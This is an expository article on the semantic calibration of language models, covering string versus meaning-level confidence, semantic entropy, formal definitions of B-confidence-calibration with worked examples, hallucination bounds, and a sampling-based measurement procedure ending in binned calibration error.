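# Confidence calibration of language models over semantic classes

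## Calibration and the units in which a language model can be confident

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities that a forecaster gives and how often the forecast events happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated at 80% if it rains on 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. The same test works for a classifier, a program that puts each input into one of a fixed list of categories and attaches a probability to its choice. Among the images that it labels with 80% confidence, 80% of the labels should be right. The classifier is overconfident if fewer are right and underconfident if more are. Calibration is a property of a collection of cases, so one dry day after an 80% forecast is almost no evidence against the forecaster.

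Calibration is harder to test in language models because they answer in free text. A classifier assigns one probability to each category, whereas a language model assigns one to every possible text, and many texts give the same answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that can name France's capital as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". How the probability divides among the three doesn't matter to someone deciding how far to trust the answer. The paper therefore sorts the possible texts into classes by meaning, takes the probability of the most probable class as the model's confidence, and checks whether that confidence matches how often the class is right. It calls this property semantic calibration. The general form, B-confidence-calibration, allows any rule B for sorting texts into classes.

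### From tokens to strings

A language model works in tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a question and whatever part of the answer already exists, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The probability of a whole string follows by multiplication. For a question $x$ and an answer $s$ made of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$,

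$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}).$$

A string's probability is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, none of which exceeds 1, so longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. A text of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability below one in a billion, even if every other text the model might have written would have made the same point.

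To produce an answer, the software draws a token from the distribution, appends it, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. Before applying softmax, it divides all the scores by a setting called temperature. At temperature 1 the division changes nothing, and over many repetitions each string appears about as often as its probability implies, so repeated sampling estimates the model's own distribution. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens more strongly, and in the limit of 0 the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

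Calibration also depends on how the model was trained. A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers usually then post-train it to follow instructions, using example answers (supervised fine-tuning), preferences between answers, or reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. Both base and post-trained models can write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer. Two chains of thought rarely match word for word, even when they end in the same number, so the probability of the full string is not a useful measure of confidence in that number.

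### The capital of Australia

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model can give only five answers. The figures are invented. In the token counts, each word, "'s" and full stop is one token, and the end marker is left out.

| Answer string | Probability | Tokens | Length-normalised score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | Sydney |
| "Canberra" | 0.28 | 1 | 0.28 | Canberra |
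| "It's Canberra." | 0.22 | 4 | 0.68 | Canberra |
| "The capital is Canberra." | 0.15 | 5 | 0.68 | Canberra |
| "Melbourne" | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | Melbourne |

The most likely string is "Sydney", with a probability of 0.30. But three of the strings name Canberra, and their combined probability is 0.28 + 0.22 + 0.15 = 0.65. Grouping the strings by meaning therefore changes the top answer from Sydney, at 30% confidence, to the correct answer, Canberra, at 65%, even though the model's distribution over strings is the same.

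Researchers use the word "confidence" for at least four quantities, and the example separates them. String probability is the second column of the table. Semantic confidence is the 0.65, the probability of the largest class, where a class $c$ has the summed probability of its strings:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x).$$

A token's probability depends on its position in the answer. "Canberra" has a probability of 0.28 as the first token, but 1 after the words "The capital is", because only one of the five answers begins that way. Neither number is the model's confidence that Canberra is the capital. The fourth quantity, stated confidence (called verbalized confidence in the literature), is what the model writes when a user asks how sure it is, for instance "90%". That "90%" is itself generated text with its own token probabilities, and it has no necessary mathematical relation to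 the 0.65.

Temperature acts on tokens rather than classes, so lowering it can shift probability from a right answer with several phrasings to a wrong answer with only one. In this example, everything after the first token is certain, so a temperature of 0.5 squares the first-token probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Canberra's share drops from 0.65 to 0.62 and Sydney's rises from 0.30 to 0.37. Under greedy decoding, the model answers "Sydney" every time.

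The first three quantities are equal when a question has options labelled A to D and the model answers with a single letter. That letter is one token, the whole string, and the only string in its class, so the product has one factor and the sum has one term. The same is true of true/false questions. In both cases, the model's stated confidence can still differ from the other three quantities.

Grouping by meaning also affects how answers are marked. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022) point out in *Calibrated Interpretation* that a measurement of calibration can be only as good as the measurement of accuracy behind it, and that accuracy is hard to measure when one proposition can be stated in many ways. They studied models that translate instructions into programs, partly because programs leave less room for paraphrase. Even so, exact-match marking will reject "x > 0 AND x < 5" if the reference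 has the two conditions in the other order.

### Surface forms that compete

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the Canberra problem in *Surface Form Competition*, before anyone applied it to calibration. They used GPT-2 and GPT-3 to answer multiple-choice questions by computing the string probability of each option and picking the highest. One question asks what a human should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but the model puts much of its probability on "Bathtub" and "A bathtub", which are not options, and leaves little for the rarer phrase "whirlpool bath". Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but when the researchers replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" had the higher probability.

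*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), a follow-up paper, measures the effect by taking, for each listed option, the probability of all its synonyms together minus the probability of the option as written, and adding up the differences. With "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne" as the listed options, the total in the example is 0.65 − 0.28 = 0.37. The paper also states that competition is harmless if the strings outside the list hold less probability than the gap between the top two listed options, because no reassignment of that probability can then change which option comes first. In the example, the outside strings hold 0.37 and the gap is 0.02, so competition could put the wrong city first.

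The longer phrasings of "Canberra" lose out partly because of their length. Length normalisation compensates by replacing the string probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, $p(s \mid x)^{1/n}$, shown in the fourth column of the table. This raises the two Canberra sentences to 0.68, above "Sydney", but only because the method favours long answers and the long answers in this example happen to be right. If the model instead gave "Canberra" 0.65, "Melbourne" 0.05 and the five-token sentence "The capital is Sydney." 0.30, the Sydney sentence would score 0.79 after normalisation and beat "Canberra" at 0.65, although the model would be more than twice as likely to name Canberra. Normalisation also does not change the ranking of two phrasings of equal length, which still split the probability of their shared meaning.

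The normalised scores are also no longer probabilities, because the five in the table add up to 2.00. One can group them by meaning and rescale them. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) compares seven versions of semantic confidence, including a measure of this type. If we count each string in the table once, the Canberra class gets 0.82. The class is correct, but 0.82 is no longer the rate at which the model gives that answer.

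Length normalisation has had equally mixed results. Holtzman and colleagues found that, with the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, but lowered it from 61.0% to 57.4% on CommonsenseQA, the source of the whirlpool bath example. Averaging over tokens also calls for caution because, as Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme note, many easy tokens in a long enough sequence can hide the one doubtful token that the answer depends on.

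Holtzman and colleagues divided each option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral lead-in such as "the answer is:", to correct for the low probability of rare phrases. With the largest GPT-3, this gave the best or joint best accuracy on 62.5% of the datasets, compared with 18.75% for length normalisation. The method works well for choosing an option, but it produces a ratio that can exceed 1 and cannot be compared with a rate of correct answers, so calibration requires the sum of the probabilities over the class instead.

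### Early results on multiple choice

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, avoided competing phrasings by using questions with lettered options shown in the prompt. It tested base models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters and took the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that option. The largest models were well calibrated on BIG Bench, a broad collection of tasks, on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and even on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size, and improved further when the prompt contained a few worked examples.

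Kadavath and colleagues stressed that the good calibration depended largely on the multiple-choice format. They would not have expected calibrated answers if the model could not see the options, because "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would split the probability between them. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell. The 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too seldom, even with twenty examples in the prompt. The early success was therefore in weighing a few concrete, visible alternatives against each other, and an open question demands considerably more than that.

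They also briefly checked a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its calibration looked very poor, which did not surprise them, since such training tends to concentrate probability on the outputs that earn the most reward. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on the three evaluations they tried. They warned that heavier training might cause miscalibration that no single temperature could correct.

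To turn open questions back into multiple choice, the researchers first had the model produce an answer. They then showed it that answer, asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false, and took the probability of "(A)", which they called P(True). P(True) does not fit neatly among the four kinds of confidence, because it is a token probability but the token represents a judgement about the meaning of a whole answer. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%, but it improved with examples. It also needs a second query, whereas semantic confidence is computed directly from the distribution over answers.

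### Voting and semantic entropy

Grouping sampled answers became common through self-consistency, a method for improving accuracy that Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The model writes several chains of thought for one question, and the software discards the reasoning and selects the most frequent final answer. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains the intuition that several sound lines of reasoning lead to the same correct answer, while faulty ones tend to lead to different answers. On tasks such as the mathematics sets AQuA and GSM8K, voting raised the accuracy of large models of the time, such as GPT-3 and PaLM-540B, by 12 to 18 percentage points over a single greedy chain of thought.

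Many people mistakenly think Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a model trained on their writing may well make the same mistake consistently. The size of the majority is then of interest, but a vote uses only the winning answer, so 26 votes out of 50 and 50 out of 50 lead to the same output. The winning answer's share of the votes is an estimate of semantic confidence, and Nakkiran and colleagues list the paper on self-consistency among the forerunners of their own measure.

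A second line of work grouped answers by meaning in order to measure doubt. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy, the entropy of the distribution over meanings:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x).$$

Entropy is 0 when one outcome has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. In their illustration, a model gives "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over strings is 0.94, and it would be the same if the second answer were "Rome". The entropy over meanings is 0.33. In the Australian example, grouping answers by meaning lowers the entropy from 1.49 to 0.79. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues extended this idea to detect confabulations, by which they mean answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

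Semantic entropy and semantic confidence summarise the same classes differently. If the 0.35 probability not assigned to Canberra were spread evenly over seven other cities, semantic confidence would still be 0.65, but semantic entropy would rise from 0.79 to 1.33. One can check whether a model with 65% confidence is right 65% of the time. An entropy of 0.79 does not correspond to any particular rate of being right, so it must be converted into a probability before its calibration can be checked in this way.

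### Ranking right above wrong

Researchers have therefore mostly judged semantic entropy by discrimination, or how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which for a measure of uncertainty is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy scored 0.83 with the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, an open model. Counting the distinct meanings among ten sampled answers scored 0.79. The ten answers had 1.89 distinct meanings on average when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong.

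AUROC depends only on how confidence scores rank the answers, so halving every score leaves it unchanged but can ruin calibration. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and assigns 0.60 confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated on that set, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it instead assigns 0.99 to the right answers and 0.90 to the wrong ones, its AUROC is 1, but every answer given 90% confidence is wrong. Lamb and colleagues criticize work on semantic uncertainty for largely testing discrimination and neglecting calibration, although neither implies the other.

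The choice of test can also affect which settings researchers use. Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy ranked answers best at a temperature of 0.5, where the samples no longer follow the model's original distribution. That temperature is sensible for ranking, but results obtained with it do not show whether the model's probabilities at temperature 1 are accurate.

They left calibration aside because, they argued, scoring the probability of a correct answer would require adding up the probabilities of every possible way of phrasing it, which is intractable for free text. Nakkiran and colleagues avoid this sum by drawing 50 answers per question at temperature 1 and taking the share that falls into the largest class. This requires only a way to decide which of the 50 answers agree.

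## What perfect B-confidence-calibration requires

Nakkiran and colleagues call the sorting rule B a collapsing function. It takes a question $x$ and an answer string $s$ and returns a class number $B_x(s)$ between 1 and $K$. $K$ must be finite but can be as large as needed.

The questions come from a probability distribution $D$ over pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is the whole prompt, including any instructions and worked examples, and $y$ is a reference answer, the string that the test's makers supply as correct. Usually, $D$ gives every pair in a test set equal probability.

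We write $\pi_x(k)$ for the total probability of the strings that $B$ sends to class $k$, the sum that gave Canberra 0.65. The top class, $k^*$, is the one with the highest total, and $\pi_x(k^*)$ is the model's confidence. The top class depends on the question, and any fixed rule can break ties.

$B$ also does the marking. The reference string goes through the same function, and the top class is right if $B_x(y) = k^*$, so a model that writes "It's Paris" gets full credit when the reference reads "Paris". The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{B_x(y) = k^*\}$ is 1 if the top class is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model is B-confidence-calibrated on $D$ if

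$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{1}\{B_x(y) = k^*\} - \pi_x(k^*) \;\big|\; \pi_x(k^*)\,\big] = 0.$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over pairs drawn from $D$, and the bar restricts that average to questions with one particular confidence. The top class must be right on 70% of the questions where it has probability 0.7, and the same must hold at every other confidence that occurs.

### One hundred questions

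Suppose $D$ consists of 100 questions, and two models have the same confidences on them but different results.

| Confidence | Questions | Right, Model 1 | Right, Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 45 (90%) | 40 (80%) |
| 0.6 | 30 | 18 (60%) | 23 (77%) |
| 0.3 | 20 | 6 (30%) | 6 (30%) |
| Average 0.69 | 100 | 69 (69%) | 69 (69%) |

Both models have an average confidence of 0.69 and an accuracy of 69%. Model 1 is calibrated, because its accuracy equals its confidence in every row. Model 2 is overconfident at 0.9, where it answers five too few questions correctly, and underconfident at 0.6, where it answers five too many correctly. These errors cancel in the total, so they show up only when accuracy is measured separately at each confidence level, as the conditioning bar in the formula requires.

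A third model, which has a confidence of 0.69 on every question and is right on 69 of the 100, is also perfectly calibrated, but a constant confidence doesn't distinguish between questions. Someone who accepts only the answers that Model 1 gives with confidence 0.9 gets 50 answers, five of them wrong. The third model's confidence can't be used to select answers this way. Kalai and Vempala point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a weather forecaster who announces the annual average chance of rain every day is calibrated in the same trivial way.

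### The choice of B

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.4, "It's Paris" 0.3 and "Rome" 0.3 on every question in a group about cities. The references are always a bare city name. The table compares three choices of $B$ under two sets of references.

| Rule B | Confidence | Accuracy if 70% of references read "Paris" and 30% "Rome" | Accuracy if 40% read "Paris" and 60% "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
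| Each string is its own class | 0.4 | 70%: underconfident | 40%: calibrated |
| Strings that name the same city share a class | 0.7 | 70%: calibrated | 40%: overconfident |
| All strings share one class | 1.0 | 100%: calibrated | 100%: calibrated |

The top two rows show that a model can be calibrated on its top class but not its top string, or the reverse. When 70% of the references are "Paris", the model has the right confidence in the city but looks underconfident in the string, because it splits its confidence between two phrasings and the references use only one. When 40% are "Paris", the split happens to give the string the right probability, but the model's confidence in the city is 30 points too high.

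In the bottom row, every answer agrees with every reference, so confidence and accuracy are both 100% for any model on any test. Every model is therefore perfectly calibrated, and this calibration gives no information about the model. How informative a finding of calibration is depends on the distinctions that $B$ draws. Merging classes does not always make calibration easier. When 40% of the references are "Paris", merging the two phrasings destroys calibration, and merging the cities as well restores it.

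The definition allows rules that have nothing to do with meaning, such as sorting answers by their first letter or their language. Nakkiran and colleagues keep $B$ general because a model may be calibrated for some choices of $B$ and not for others, and they want a theory that predicts which.

### The choice of D

A model can be calibrated on a mixture of questions but miscalibrated on each kind of question in it. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 on every question in a test that is half trivia and half arithmetic. If it gets 50% of the trivia and 90% of the arithmetic right, it is right 70% of the time and perfectly calibrated on the test. Yet it is overconfident by 20 points on trivia and underconfident by 20 points on arithmetic, and someone who asks it only trivia questions will trust it too much.

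The reverse cannot happen. If a model is calibrated on trivia and on arithmetic separately, its accuracy at each confidence is correct in both parts, and so is any weighted average of the two. Good results on several separate datasets are therefore stronger evidence than the same result on the pooled data. (Calibration on many overlapping groups of cases at once is called multicalibration.)

One can't divide $D$ indefinitely, though. If $D$ contains a single question with a single reference, the top class is either right or wrong, so the model is calibrated only if it is right with a confidence of 1. Testing any other confidence requires a group of questions, which someone has to choose.

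### Top-label and full calibration

Calibration errors for different answers can also cancel out. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) gives an example with two equally common kinds of patient. A classifier predicts disease 1 for one kind and disease 2 for the other, always with a confidence of 0.6. Its predictions of disease 1 are right 20% of the time, and its predictions of disease 2 are always right. Its overall accuracy is 60%, so it is confidence-calibrated, even though its confidence is off by 40 percentage points for every patient. A patient who knows which disease the classifier predicted wants to know how often that prediction is right.

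Gupta and Ramdas therefore propose top-label calibration, which requires accuracy to equal confidence among cases that share both a predicted class and a confidence. They found a milder version of the problem in an image classifier of the time. Overall, its predictions with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.6 were right about as often as they should have been, but accuracy was about 20% for one class and 90% for another.

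*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives "top-label calibration" as another name for confidence calibration, but Gupta and Ramdas use it for the stricter condition. Here the term has the stricter meaning.

Top-label calibration works well when the same few labels recur, as in yes/no questions, where a model might be overconfident in "yes" and underconfident in "no". It is hard to apply to open-ended questions. "Canberra" may be the top class on only one or two questions in a test, which is too few to estimate accuracy. And if $B$ numbers the classes separately for each question, class 1 may be "Canberra" on one question and "72" on the next, so grouping by class number would be meaningless. Confidence calibration avoids both problems because it ignores the labels.

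Full B-calibration applies to every class instead of only the top one. Write $e_{B_x(y)}$ for the list of $K$ numbers with a 1 in the place of the reference's class and 0 elsewhere. The condition is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, e_{B_x(y)} - \pi_x \;\big|\; \pi_x \,\big] = 0.$$

Full calibration requires that, among questions on which the model has the same distribution over all classes, each class is right as often as its probability implies. Suppose a model gives flu 0.70, a cold 0.29 and meningitis 0.01 for a group of patients, of whom 70% have flu, 20% a cold and 10% meningitis. It passes confidence and top-label calibration because flu is right 70% of the time. It fails full calibration because, among other errors, it underestimates meningitis, which could be fatal. The 2025 review makes the general point that full calibration matters in safety-critical uses, where the right action may depend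 on an unlikely outcome with severe consequences.

Full calibration implies top-label calibration, which implies confidence calibration, because each weaker condition averages over groups in which the stronger one already holds. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, traces confidence calibration to a 2017 paper by Guo, Pleiss, Sun and Weinberger, who did not use the name. Confidence calibration became popular partly because full calibration is hard to work with. Gupta and Ramdas cite earlier work showing that full calibration is infeasible to achieve or verify with as few as four or five classes, and an open question can have thousands. Nakkiran and colleagues define full B-calibration but regard it as too strong to expect of language models in general, though they think their theory extends to top-label calibration.

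### From strings to classes

Unlike confidence calibration, full calibration is preserved when strings are grouped into classes. If a model is fully calibrated over strings and $B$ depends only on the string, the model is also fully B-calibrated.

The proof is short. Let $M$ be the number of possible strings, which is finite if answers have a maximum length. Treat $p_x$ as the list of their $M$ probabilities, and let $\tilde{y}$ be the list with a 1 in the place of the reference string and 0 elsewhere. Full calibration over strings means that $\mathbb{E}[\tilde{y} - p_x \mid p_x] = 0$. Nakkiran and colleagues represent the collapsing function as a matrix $\mathbf{B}$ with $K$ rows and $M$ columns, which has a 1 in row $k$ and column $s$ if string $s$ belongs to class $k$, and a 0 otherwise. Multiplying by this matrix adds up the entries within each class, so $\mathbf{B} p_x = \pi_x$ and $\mathbf{B}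 \tilde{y} = e_{B(y)}$. The matrix is the same for every question and can therefore come outside the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e_{B(y)} - \pi_x \mid p_x\big] = \mathbf{B}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\tilde{y} - p_x \mid p_x\big] = 0.$$

This average is over questions with the same distribution over strings, $p_x$, but full B-calibration requires the average error to be zero over questions with the same distribution over classes, $\pi_x$. Each $p_x$ determines exactly one $\pi_x$, so the questions that share a $\pi_x$ consist of one or more complete groups, each with a single $p_x$. The average error is zero in each group, so it is zero over all of them together, which completes the proof.

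The Paris example is consistent with this because the model was not fully calibrated over strings. It gave "It's Paris" a probability of 0.3, but that string was never the reference. Under full calibration over strings, the reference would be "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 30% and "Rome" 30%. Paris would then be correct 70% of the time and Rome 30%, matching the model's class probabilities.

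The proof can fail if $B$ also depends on the question, as it does in semantic calibration. "Washington" and "George Washington" are the same answer if the question asks for the first US president, but different answers if it asks which of two universities is in St. Louis. Suppose the university question makes up 60% of $D$, with the reference "Washington", and the president question makes up the other 40%, with the reference "George Washington". On both questions, the model assigns 0.6 to "Washington" and 0.4 to "George Washington". These probabilities match the frequencies of the references, so the model is fully calibrated over strings. On the president question, both strings fall into one class, with a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 100%. On the university question, the top class has a confidence of 0.6 but is always correct, so the model is underconfident by 40 points at 0.6. The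 two questions have different matrices, so the proof can't move a single matrix outside the average. The proof works again if the strings are fully calibrated within each group of questions that share both $p_x$ and $B_x$.

Even where it holds, the theorem cannot explain why real models would be semantically calibrated, because they can almost never satisfy its premise. Two different open questions hardly ever produce exactly the same distribution over strings, so conditioning on the distribution leaves a single question in each group. If that question has one fixed reference, the model must give the reference string a probability of 1. Taken literally, confidence calibration has a similar problem, because an exact confidence such as 0.6537 may never occur twice. But confidence is a single number, so one can pool questions with similar confidences. Pooling questions with similar probabilities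 for millions of strings is impractical. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore start from another property, local loss optimality, which concerns whether simple adjustments could lower the model's loss.

### What a calibrated model can still get wrong

A calibrated model need not be accurate. Its overall accuracy equals its average confidence, so a model that has a confidence of 0.2 on every question and answers a fifth of them correctly is perfectly calibrated. The most probable of $K$ classes has a probability of at least $1/K$, so a calibrated model must be right at least half the time if there are two classes, but can be wrong almost every time if there are thousands.

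Calibration also permits confident errors, except at a confidence of exactly 1. Model 1 in the table above gave five wrong answers with a confidence of 0.9, and its calibration does not identify which five. A calibrated model that gives 10,000 answers with a confidence of 0.99 gets about 100 wrong, and those could all be on one topic.

The confidence applies to the top class, which may not be the answer the user sees. If the software draws one answer at temperature 1, the answer will sometimes come from another class. In the cities example, 70% of the references are "Paris", so the top class is right 70% of the time. A single random draw is right when the draw and the reference are both Paris or both Rome, so its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, even though the model's calibrated confidence is 0.70.

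The definition handles abstention badly. $B$ will normally treat "I don't know" as another answer and give it its own class. If "I don't know" is never the reference answer, a model that writes it with a probability of 0.95 has a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of zero. The definition counts this model as severely overconfident, although it has claimed nothing false.

### Whether calibration forces hallucination

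Kalai and Vempala argued that calibration can make false statements unavoidable. In their simplified model of language, each document contains at most one "factoid", an arbitrary piece of information such as who ate what for lunch, where and on which day. All training documents are true, false factoids vastly outnumber true ones, and nobody can infer an unseen fact from the seen ones. The language model writes documents without a prompt.

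The argument starts from a result in statistics known as the Good–Turing estimate. The share of training documents whose fact appears exactly once is a good estimate of how often a new document will contain a fact that the training data lacks. If half of all posts about lunch report a fact that appears only once, about half of future posts will report something new. A calibrated model has to give unseen factoids roughly that much probability, because otherwise it would generate the familiar ones more often than they occur in real language. But the model cannot tell which unseen factoids are true, and nearly all of them are false. The result is a lower bound that holds with high probability:

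$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{share of facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \text{small terms}.$$

The small terms shrink as the training set grows and as false factoids increasingly outnumber true ones. In the example, a calibrated model would invent about half of its lunch reports. The bound gives no reason to expect invented book titles, because most real titles appear in many documents. It also gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic, which follows learnable rules.

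Kalai and Vempala use "calibrated" in a different sense from B-confidence-calibration. They compare the probability $g(y)$ that the model generates a factoid $y$ with the frequency $p(y)$ of that factoid in real language. A model is calibrated in their sense if the factoids it generates with a probability of one in a million have an average frequency of one in a million, and likewise for every other probability. B-confidence-calibration instead compares the model's confidence in an answer with how often that answer is right.

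Both notions group text by meaning. Kalai and Vempala reject calibration of tokens because one fact has many phrasings, and they note that old models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated on tokens but still wrote gibberish. Their function for extracting the factoid from a document is a collapsing function that depends on the string alone. But their setting has no prompts, so $D$ has only one $x$. B-confidence-calibration would then constrain only the probability of the most likely factoid, and full B-calibration would require $g$ and $p$ to be identical. Kalai and Vempala's condition lies between these, since it lets the model spread probability evenly over a group of factoids if the group's total is correct. They concede that this condition may be intractable to measure in many models. They also reproduce calibration curves for GPT-4, but warn that these come from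 a multiple-choice test and show a different kind of calibration.

"Hallucination" also has a special meaning here. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the framework has no semantic notion of truth, and a fact is anything with positive probability in the distribution of documents. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. Kalai and Vempala adopted the definition to simplify the notation and state that their results hold without it.

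Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that receive prompts and may answer "I don't know". They relate generation to an easier task, telling valid strings from errors. For this task, they label a string valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors, and they test the labels on an equal mix of valid text and random errors. In the version without prompts, with $|\mathcal{V}|$ valid strings, they prove that

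$$\text{error rate} \ge 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

A model that cannot recognise errors must therefore generate them, unless $\delta$ is large. For example, each person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least 20% of all birthdays wrong.

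Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration at only one threshold. It is the difference between the share of training text and the share of the model's output made up of strings with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. A model that gives every string the same probability has a $\delta$ of zero, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is weaker than the usual calibration error. Their theorem about birthdays and similar facts also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, so it does not group strings by meaning. They reprint the GPT-4 curves as evidence that base models are often calibrated, but those curves show confidence in the letters A to D, which is not the quantity in the theorem. Their mathematical argument that training keeps $\delta$ small is better evidence.

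Neither paper concludes that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know". It never hallucinates, and the theorem implies only that its $\delta$ must be large. It would also fail B-confidence-calibration on a test without "I don't know" among the references.

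The theorems also do not imply that a semantically calibrated model makes confident mistakes. Suppose a model has no information about people's birthdays and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Almost every date it produces is false, but it is perfectly calibrated because its confidence is 1/365 and its top date is right for about one person in 365. Repeated sampling would reveal that it is guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Three answers are too few to estimate its confidence, but their disagreement is what one would expect from guessing. A model that gives the same wrong date every time has a confidence of 1 in a false answer, and if it does so on more than a negligible share of questions, it is not calibrated.

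## How semantic calibration is measured from samples

The full procedure by which Nakkiran and colleagues measure semantic calibration has seven steps:

1. Take 10,000 random questions from a test set, or the whole set if it is smaller.
2. Put five worked examples from the same dataset before each question. The examples show the style of answer wanted: a word or short phrase, a full sentence, or a chain of thought.
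3. Draw 50 answers at temperature 1.
4. Reduce each answer to a short canonical form, such as "seattle" or "72".
5. If the question is not mathematical, group the canonical forms that have the same meaning.
6. Find the largest class. Its share of the answers is the semantic confidence.
7. Compare the largest class with the reference answer, and record a 1 if they match and a 0 if they don't.

A test set of 10,000 questions therefore needs half a million answers for each combination of model and answer style.

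Simple string parsing handles step 4 for short answers and for chains of thought, which end with "My answer is:" followed by the answer. For full sentences, the researchers use Qwen3-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They instruct it to expand abbreviations, write numbers as digits, put full dates into one format and keep only the most precise part of a place name, so that "Seattle, Washington" becomes "Seattle". They also tell it not to correct a wrong answer or fill in missing information. The software then converts everything to lower case, strips spaces and standardises mathematical notation.

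In step 5, the same Qwen model judges whether two answers agree. It takes the question and both answers as input and outputs "Yes" or "No". Mathematical answers skip this step because the software can compare numbers and symbols directly.

Suppose the question is where Jimi Hendrix was born, and the 50 short answers are "Seattle" 31 times, "Seattle, WA" 12 times and "Vancouver" 7 times (the counts are invented). The most common string makes up 0.62 of the answers. If the judge groups the two forms of Seattle into one class, the semantic confidence is 43/50 = 0.86. The reference answer is "Seattle", so the question contributes the pair (0.86, 1) to the results, where 1 means correct.

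The prompt's five example sentences deliberately vary in structure to encourage the model to phrase one answer in many ways, which makes the full-sentence style a harder test of the grouping. Some models, Qwen's in particular, wrote out their reasoning even when the prompt asked for a single word, so the researchers discarded short-style answers to mathematics questions if they ran past about 15 characters before the first line break. For those models, the measured confidence describes only the cases where the model answered directly.

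### Binned calibration error

The procedure leaves one pair of confidence and correctness per question, and a calibration measure has to condense thousands of pairs into one number. The most common choice is binned expected calibration error (ECE). It divides the range from 0 to 1 into $L$ bins, usually of equal width, and compares the average confidence with the accuracy in each:

$$\text{binned ECE} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{n_\ell}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_\ell - \text{conf}_\ell\big|,$$

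where $n_\ell$ of the $n$ questions fall in bin $\ell$. For Model 2 in the earlier table of 100 questions, whose errors cancel in the overall average, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.167 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.10.

ECE can change drastically when the confidences barely move. If a model has a confidence of 0.5 on every question and is right on half of them, it is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is 0. If its confidence rises to 0.501 on the questions it gets right and falls to 0.499 on the others, the ECE without bins jumps to 0.499, because accuracy is 1 at the higher confidence and 0 at the lower one. Ten equal bins also give 0.499, because one of their edges lies at 0.5. With fifteen equal bins, both confidences fall into the same bin and the ECE is 0. Bin edges matter for semantic confidence in particular, because 50 samples give only multiples of 0.02, and shares of exactly 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7 lie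 on the edges of ten equal bins.

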